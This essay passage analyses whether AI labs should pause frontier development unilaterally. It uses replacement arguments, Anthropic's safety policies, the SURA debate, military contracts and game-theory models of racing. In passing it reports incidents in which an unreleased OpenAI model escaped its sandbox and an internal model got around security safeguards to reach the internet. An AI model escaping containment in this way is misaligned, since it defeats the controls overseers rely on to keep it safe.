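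Longer delays would require rivals to stop too. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. No developer has a 14-year lead, so none could cause that delay by stopping alone.

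## Labs: whether the replacement would do more harm

People who run AI labs usually argue that somebody else would build the technology anyway, and would build it less carefully. If they are right, h′ is larger than h in the formula, and V falls below zero if the gap is wide enough. The older chemist used the same reasoning when he urged George to take the weapons job.

### Someone other than Google

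Sam Altman made this argument before OpenAI existed, in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that became public during Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI lab, the year before. Altman suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and OpenAI launched that December.

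Altman had proposed OpenAI to keep Google from being first, and OpenAI did beat Google to a popular chatbot, releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had built a similar one, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency and hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard, which it opened to the public within four months.

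By then Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, hoping to develop AI more safely. Musk, who had also left, founded xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative too. Each new lab added a competitor to the race.

### The race to the top

Amodei's case for Anthropic depends more on influencing other companies than on beating them, a plan he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its reputation attracts people its rivals also want to hire. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He denies that the plan is to rush to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one.

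The difficulty, as he concedes, is that a company has the most influence when it leads, and leading also speeds up the whole field.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced other labs and governments. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training and release of more capable models to stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require something similar. But Anthropic did not develop the idea alone. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he and the independent evaluator METR developed such policies in 2023 and pitched them to companies. The British government was also asking labs for safety policies that autumn. Rivals might well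 have adopted similar frameworks without Anthropic, though probably more slowly.

### How much safer a lab has to be

Suppose that without a particular careful lab, its rivals would build powerful AI with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. The careful lab's own chance is 10 percent, and if it competes, it has a 30 percent chance of getting there first. (These numbers are invented.) The overall risk with the lab in the race is

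0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 percent

This is three points lower than without it, so V is negative and the argument holds. But the calculation assumes that the lab has no effect on anyone else and that competition doesn't change the lab.

| Case | Lab's own risk | Rivals' risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It competes and affects nobody | 10% | 20% | 17% |
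| It makes everyone hurry, raising every risk by a quarter | 12.5% | 25% | 21.25% |
| Everyone hurries, but rivals also copy its safeguards | 12.5% | 20% | 17.75% |
| The same, but its own standards fall to its rivals' original level | 25% | 20% | 21.5% |

For the argument to hold, the lab has to be safer than its rivals, stay safer under competition, and not add more risk by speeding up the field than it removes by improving it. In this example, a lab half as dangerous as its rivals does harm by competing if its presence raises everyone's risk by more than about 18 percent.

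The arithmetic also explains why labs want to lead. If the careful lab's chance of being first were 60 percent rather than 30, the overall risk would be 14 percent, and the lab could raise everyone's risk by up to 43 percent before doing net harm. But a lab usually improves its chance of being first by working faster, which tends to make its rivals hurry too.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This limited how far competition could push the company, but Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026.

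Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. In that case, how fast AI advanced would depend on whichever companies had the weakest protections, and more careful companies would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

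If Anthropic stopped, the fastest remaining developer would set the pace, and most of Anthropic's customers and staff would probably go to OpenAI or Google. So h′ depends on how careful those two companies are. The argument about the weakest protections compares Anthropic with the wrong developer, because a much more careless developer that is far behind matters only if it could catch up.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old policy would eventually have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers, and that the company could have managed this in time only by pausing, possibly for years. He might favour a pause if other companies were sure to do the same, or if it made governments take notice. But he expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous.

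Karnofsky's example comes from biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped work in that position would seem to be raising a false alarm, though he allows that pausing alone to warn others could one day be the best option.

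Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

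Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic says it is worried about, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The first promise would rarely apply when OpenAI can release a comparable model 16 days after Claude Mythos Preview.

Other companies reason similarly. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the head of Google DeepMind has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. When these companies cite one another, each becomes part of the others' reason for continuing.

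### Alexander's fallback plan

Some people think worried labs should stop anyway. In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and argued against it in his essay *Against SURA*. As he defines it, companies that take the danger seriously must stop, whatever they expect their competitors to do. Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety, and governments that take it seriously should restrict AI, even if other countries won't.

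Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. Plan C applies if there isn't one. As the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), safety-minded companies would build up a lead, then use it to pause together just before the danger. During the pause, they would make one system safe and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

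Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises the reasoning. Plan A probably won't happen, so Plan C works in a large share of the futures that turn out well. If the most careful people leave the leading companies, they give up much of the chance that Plan C will work in return for a somewhat better chance of Plan A. Alexander doubts they would get even that. He thinks SURA makes sense only if you accept some combination of four claims: that making AI safe during a race is close to hopeless, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help to bring about a pause.

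The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with Alexander. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.)

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander about how much may depend on Plan C. But he thinks that while a mass departure would hurt that plan, a few people or one company stopping might help both plans by warning everyone else. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that could kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. This is a fair point about individual researchers, since a leading lab can replace one of them without losing its lead. It applies less well to a whole company, whose departure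 would change who leads.

Buterin objects to the reasoning itself. He compares Alexander's plan with a US entrepreneur's openly nationalist post about AI and calls them "basically the exact same thing", because both argue that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He also quotes an older essay by Alexander that distinguishes *symmetric* weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from *asymmetric* ones, such as logical debate, which favour whoever is right. Racing to build AI is symmetric, because it works just as well for people who wrongly believe they are the good guys.

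Plan C also needs a lead long enough to be useful. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on safety when the time comes. That would leave the plan with the cost of the race and very little of the pause that was supposed to justify it. (The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacks the weakest version of stopping alone, and prefers a pause that ends if nobody follows.)

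### Lesser evils

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length the analogies Alexander used to answer Buterin. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, Democratic candidates to drop out because both American parties lie, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

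Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them as well. In another, a social media platform is so addictive that it is killing its users, and some people build an equally deadly competitor that they plan to make safe once everyone has joined.

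The two sets of analogies differ mainly in how far h is below h′. Ukraine does not risk killing everyone on both sides by defending itself, so the gap is very large. Pace's second platform kills people just as the first does, so the gap is close to zero until its owners keep their promise. Neither set gives us a reason to think a careful lab is more like Ukraine or more like the second platform. That depends on how likely the lab is to make superintelligence safe, which the two men disagree about.

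Pace's Mexican example also includes a government that can arrest both groups. Alexander could agree with him about that case, because if somebody can stop every lab, Plan A is available. The example leaves open what the citizens should do if the government is too weak to stop the cartels.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its safety branding to win over investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

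*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible.

Amodei had answered similar charges in October, when Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed nine things he thought conflicted with Anthropic's image. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the abandoned promise to pause, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI laws. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business from before his call for a slowdown, and that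 the company needed the flexibility of the new policy. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

He also gave his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, including supporting California's AI safety law when that was politically risky, delaying Mythos, putting strict biological safeguards on its models and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Both sides may be right, because Anthropic could be unsafe and still be safer than the company that would replace it. The signatories describe Anthropic "and its rivals" as racing to build superintelligence. A lab with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would not be safe, but it could still reduce the overall risk if its rivals' chance was 20 percent. The charges that Anthropic has weakened its pledges and is racing to build self-improving AI are more damaging, because they suggest that it may not stay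 safer under competition and may be speeding up the field.

Amodei's list is reasonable evidence that Anthropic will give up some money for safety, but it doesn't show how much the company has accelerated its rivals.

Calvin also quoted a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei contradicts this in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. A company in second place could therefore keep some of its influence while putting less pressure on the leader.

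### What evidence would settle it

Every lab can say that its rivals are worse, and the people who start labs are more likely than most to believe it. The unilateralist's curse applies to them too, because the people who go ahead tend to be those who most overestimate how much safer their lab would be.

Outsiders could check whether one lab is safer by running the same tests on every lab's strongest models, including unreleased ones. Amodei has proposed that each company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that these evaluators would stay independent. He points out that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it, and asks who would pay the evaluators. He expects that if they earn a fraction of what the lab's staff do, they will end up applying for jobs there.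 Evaluators who work only at Anthropic can assess how safe it is but can't compare it with OpenAI.

A lab's effect on how fast its rivals move is harder to measure. One sign would be rivals bringing forward releases or raising spending after the lab makes an advance, as Google did after ChatGPT. To measure the lab's good influence, one could compare the rate at which rivals adopt its safeguards soon after it does with the rate at which they adopt safeguards it never used. If the rates are the same, the pressure is probably coming from somewhere else.

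A lab could also say in advance what would change its mind. Amodei writes that if Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders can't hold the company to that unless it also says which test results or incidents would make it stop.

### Google and Project Maven

Two American companies have refused military work that others were ready to do. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

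Maven continued with other contractors. Journalists reported in 2019 that the data company Palantir had taken over work on it, and in 2024 Palantir won a $480 million contract for its Maven software. The Pentagon raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion a year later. ρ was therefore close to 1, and the delay was probably short because Google worked on Maven until its contract ended.

It is less clear whether the replacement did more harm. Google had described its part as non-offensive, while Palantir's software helps commanders find and choose targets. But the Pentagon decided what it wanted from Maven, and it might have pushed Google in the same direction. Google lost whatever chance it had to resist that pressure when it left.

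The refusal also didn't change what other big companies did. Within months, the heads of Microsoft and Amazon publicly defended working with the military. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, so its refusal lasted less than seven years.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When Anthropic refused to allow this in February 2026, the government labelled it a supply chain risk.

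The replacement was OpenAI. Hours after the government announced the label on 27 February, it said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its contract allowed all lawful purposes, but Altman said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After critics called these limits weak, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

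If the limits work as Altman described them, h′ is close to what h would have been on Anthropic's terms. But the limits rely heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change or interpret loosely, and Anthropic had wanted a firmer guarantee. Its refusal may still have had some influence, because it drew public attention to those two uses just as OpenAI was agreeing its own terms. The boycott of ChatGPT also grew after the deal, which gave AI companies a commercial reason to care about such limits.

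Anthropic refused to supply the Pentagon on terms it thought wrong, even though a competitor was ready to. In the same week, it dropped its promise to pause, saying that it could not promise to stop training models while competitors continued. The two decisions are consistent if Anthropic was weighing what it would lose by refusing the contract and by pausing. It remained among the leading labs after losing the contract, but might have fallen behind during a long pause.

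Anthropic lost much more than the contract by refusing. Google had lost some business in 2018, but the government had not tried to punish it. Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal rules. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

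The appeals court's reasoning is a problem for the argument that a careful lab should keep competing so that it can influence how others use AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. Anthropic's claim to be safer than its rivals rests largely on its willingness to limit what its models do, and in this case that willingness gave the Pentagon a reason to choose a rival.

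## How rivals react when one developer slows down

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, one of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. This assumes the competitors' speed is fixed, but AI labs watch each other closely, and one lab's decision can make the others speed up or slow down.

If a lab cuts its effort by one unit and its rival's reaction slope is s, total effort falls by

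1 + s

If one developer slows down by 1 unit and its rival responds by slowing down by s units, the total slowdown is 1 + s. A negative s means the rival speeds up. The total is 0 when s is −1, because the rival fully replaces the work the first developer gave up. It is 0.6 when s is −0.4, because the rival replaces only part of that work, and 1.5 when s is 0.5, because the rival slows down too.

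This assumes that the first lab stops adjusting after its initial cut. If both labs keep reacting with a slope s of 0.5, a cut of 1 unit leads the rival to cut 0.5, which leads the first lab to cut another 0.25, and so on. This is one of Glover's spirals, but it has a limit. The total reduction approaches 1/(1 − s), or 2 units.

With several rivals, the responses add up. If four rivals each make up a quarter of one developer's cut in effort, they cancel it completely, even though none of them reacts strongly. The effect on harm also depends on how much harm each developer does per unit of effort. If a rival adds 0.4 units of effort for each unit cut (a slope of −0.4) and does twice as much harm per unit, only 20% of the reduction in harm remains.

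### Why a rival might speed up or slow down

A lab that slows down leaves customers, chips and staff for its competitors, which gives them a reason to expand. But a competitor that was hurrying only because it was afraid of losing can now take more time. The reaction depends largely on who is ahead. A lab just behind the leader may work harder when the leader slows, because it sees a chance to overtake, while a leader can relax when the lab just behind it slows.

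Game theorists represent such choices with payoff tables. Suppose labs A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. Each pair of numbers gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

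In this game, B races whatever A does, so the slope is zero, and if A slows, one fewer lab is racing. The game therefore doesn't support the claim that someone else will do it anyway *because* I abstain. People often use it to explain why no lab can stop alone, but the problem for A is that slowing leaves it worse off, and that loss belongs in K.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a lab that wins by rushing can't control what it has built.

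| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to leave and chase a hare. Each lab now does best by copying the other, so the slope is positive. If p is the chance that B slows, A should slow when

3p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means when p is above one half. Two labs that would both prefer to slow down may still race because neither expects the other to hold back.

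The first table produces replacement if racing together is instead worth −1 to each lab because it probably ends in disaster. Each lab then does best by racing when the other slows and slowing when the other races, as in the game of chicken. A's restraint makes it safe for B to race, so the slope is negative.

Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied forecasts of AI progress, questioned in a 2023 TIME essay whether AI is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, a country that arms while its enemy doesn't comes out ahead. Grace argued that in AI, the winner may be the AI itself, and rushing may be the losing move. The essay compared the labs to people standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but someone may sprint out of fear that a more careless neighbour will sprint first. This is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.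 Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

Grace's argument changes behaviour only if the labs believe it. A lab that is sure, rightly or wrongly, that it can control superintelligence will think the first table applies, and its rivals can't easily find out which table it thinks applies.

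### How a lead affects safety

Labs also choose how carefully to work. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that differ in skill and each choose a safety level from 0 to 1, which is the probability that the team avoids disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

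Suppose every team knows how skilled the others are, and the leader's advantage over the second team is Δ. If the leader chooses safety x, the second team can overtake it by choosing x − Δ. Winning that way is worth x − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)x. It will therefore overtake if

x − Δ > (1 − e)x

or x > Δ/e. The most safety the leader can choose without losing is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

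Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities.

We can use the same formula to work out which team would help most by leaving. Suppose e is 1 and three teams have skills of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6. The leader's advantage is 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

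| Team that leaves | New advantage of the leading team | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 70% |
| First | 0.1 | 90% |
| Second | 0.4 | 60% |
| Third | 0.3 | 70% |

If the second of three teams leaves, the first can be more careful. If the first leaves, the other two are almost level, and the risk rises. This supports labs that say it would be dangerous for the leader to stop, but it also means a lab in second place should consider stopping. The leader's departure would lower the risk if the gap between second and third were larger than the gap between first and second.

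The model is heavily simplified. Teams choose only once, so they can't react to a rival slowing down, and even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Several AI companies can make money at once, so a small lead probably matters less in commercial competition than in Armstrong's race, but it might matter at least as much in a race to superintelligence.

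In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two competing states over time. Each state gains technical knowledge partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, each state can wait, deploy a powerful version of the technology that it understands poorly, or deploy a weaker, safer version. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

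Whether a close race is dangerous depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the laggard is:

- If hostility is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A leader that lets it catch up therefore increases the risk.
- If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will cut corners to win. The risk then falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

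Stafford and colleagues compare competition between developers to a foot race. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they might get caught, and those far behind give up. A runner slightly behind may decide that cheating is the only way to win.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states respond by deploying more powerful versions. Further safety improvements reliably reduce the total risk only once the technology is fairly safe. A lab that pauses to do safety research and then publishes its results could therefore encourage rivals to deploy sooner.

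Their model has only two competitors, which choose when to deploy but not how fast to do research. It therefore applies better to holding back a finished AI system than to cancelling a training run.

### What people do in a race game

There is little experimental evidence on how rivals respond when one developer slows down, but one recent study suggests that they tend to slow down too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The more often players chose Unsafe, the higher their risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending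 after each further round.

Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's last move mattered more. In the fitted models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. After an opponent played Safe, players were more likely to switch to Safe. Players who were behind also took more risks, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

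The researchers looked for these patterns only after the data failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance, so somebody should repeat the experiment. In addition, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, the players reacted to each other in both directions, which is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma played once.

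### When followers copy the leader

A follower gets some of its speed from the leader. It reads the leader's papers, hires its staff and learns from its products which methods work. It may also train its models on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. OpenAI then said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

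Suppose a follower is six months behind and would progress at half its present speed if it had nobody to copy. If the leader stops and shares nothing more, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's last position. In general, a follower that is g months behind and owes a share c of its progress to the leader needs

g / (1 − c)

months. By stopping completely, the leader has halved the follower's speed, so s is 0.5.

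A leader's pause may not slow its followers immediately. If the leader stops training but keeps selling its best model, a follower can keep copying that model until it catches up. The pause then has almost no effect on the follower at first and slows it only later, so a pause of a few weeks might end before it makes any difference. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also so close in capability that each probably gains less from copying the others than a distant follower does.

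A leader can slow its followers without slowing down itself by making its models harder to copy. A commenter on StanislavKrym's 2026 LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed Chinese companies this way. The commenter suspects the American labs are therefore less worried about Chinese companies catching up, which would make it easier for the labs to slow down.

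### OpenAI and Anthropic slow down

OpenAI slowed down first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) says OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. The reports may describe the same delay or two separate ones.

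Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Days later he publicly supported "pacing" AI development. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

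On 30 November, Anthropic said it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to areas such as alignment. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026). It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

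After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to improve later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Amodei recommends that the law require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and he says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed, so the company can presumably make up most of the lost time.

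Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects the waiting periods to have a larger effect, because they slow every generation of models that helps build the next. These are his median estimates.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

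If only Anthropic waited and a rival reached these milestones first, the delay would be shorter.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up even this much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether it had just finished pretraining other models and would use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using such a public statement to hide that it was racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Moving more than 100 people is also harder to explain as part of the normal cycle. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day.

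### What rivals have done since

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". As of 5 December, no other large developer, including OpenAI and Google, is publicly known to have postponed a training run, moved staff or adopted a waiting period in response to Anthropic's announcement.

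Five days is too short to conclude that the slope is zero. Labs seldom say when they begin training, so outsiders might not notice a change. Anthropic delayed a run planned for November and announced this only on the last day of the month. Until then, rivals could respond only if they had heard about it privately. And if Lifland is right that the delay sets Anthropic back only two or three days, it gives rivals little chance to get ahead and little reason to slow down too.

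Anthropic delayed a run of its own within a few months of OpenAI's delay. If OpenAI's delay had simply created an opportunity, we would expect Anthropic to have sped up, so this counts slightly against a strongly negative slope. It doesn't show that OpenAI's restraint caused Anthropic's. OpenAI slowed down after its own model escaped, while Amodei says Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety, which it might have done whatever OpenAI did. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how fast it worked in the meantime.

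Some restraint may spread through governments instead of competitors. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since called for similar steps across the industry.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages other companies to copy its safety practices, but also leads them to race by racing itself. If this is right, the slope is positive when Anthropic speeds up. It might still be lower when Anthropic slows down, since a rival that sped up to catch Anthropic may want to stay ahead.

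### Pausing first and resuming if nobody follows

A conditional pause starts or continues only if others hold back too. A lab could promise to stop once its rivals agree, or it could stop first and resume if they don't follow. Geoffrey Irving prefers the second approach. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading lab announce that it has stopped all frontier training, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too. Its researchers would move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If other labs didn't pause as well, training would resume.

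The lab would write its own definition of the pause, so it could fit the rules to its existing teams and projects. That is much easier than negotiating one that suits every company. The lab would offer to revise the definition with other companies and governments later.

This answers Alexander's objection to stopping alone, at least in part, because the lab doesn't give up its place in the race for good. The LessWrong commenter who discussed Chinese companies suggested, for illustration, that AI might have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and 60 percent if anyone else in the race does. Suppose Anthropic has a 40 percent chance of being first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

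0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68 percent

Suppose also that a pause everyone joins would raise this to 85 percent. If a short pause fails, Anthropic's chance of being first drops to 30 percent and the overall figure to 66. The pause risks losing 2 points to gain 17, so it is worth trying if the chance that others follow is above about 11 percent. If Anthropic instead stopped for good and nobody followed, the figure would fall to 60. Stopping would then be worthwhile only if the chance that others follow was above 32 percent. (Apart from the 80 and the 60, these numbers are invented.)

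The condition can also change what rivals do. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma in the first table repeatedly, with probability δ of another round each time. A slows first and races from then on if B ever races. B can slow and get 3 in every round, or race and get 4 once and 1 in each later round. Slowing is better for B if

3 / (1 − δ) > 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is above one third. B would have raced whatever A did in a single round, but now it has a reason to match A's restraint, as states have sometimes matched each other's arms cuts. The threat loses its force if B expects to win the whole race before A can respond. It also fails if A can't see what B is doing.

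Irving disputes the common assumption that a lab would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than to pause, since the promise requires nothing until others agree. A company that makes this promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which he says companies seldom do. A lab can stop its own training runs without resolving these questions.

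A lab that pauses first has to decide whether to resume without being sure what its rivals are doing. A rival may say it has stopped while continuing smaller experiments, or it may ask for another month. The pausing lab could reduce this problem by announcing a date on which it will resume unless others have met a specific, checkable condition. Rivals can wait for the date to pass if it is close, but the lab may lose more than it can recover if it is far away. Decker's warning that trailing companies would catch up applies here too, although a pause shorter than the leader's lead limits how far they can get.

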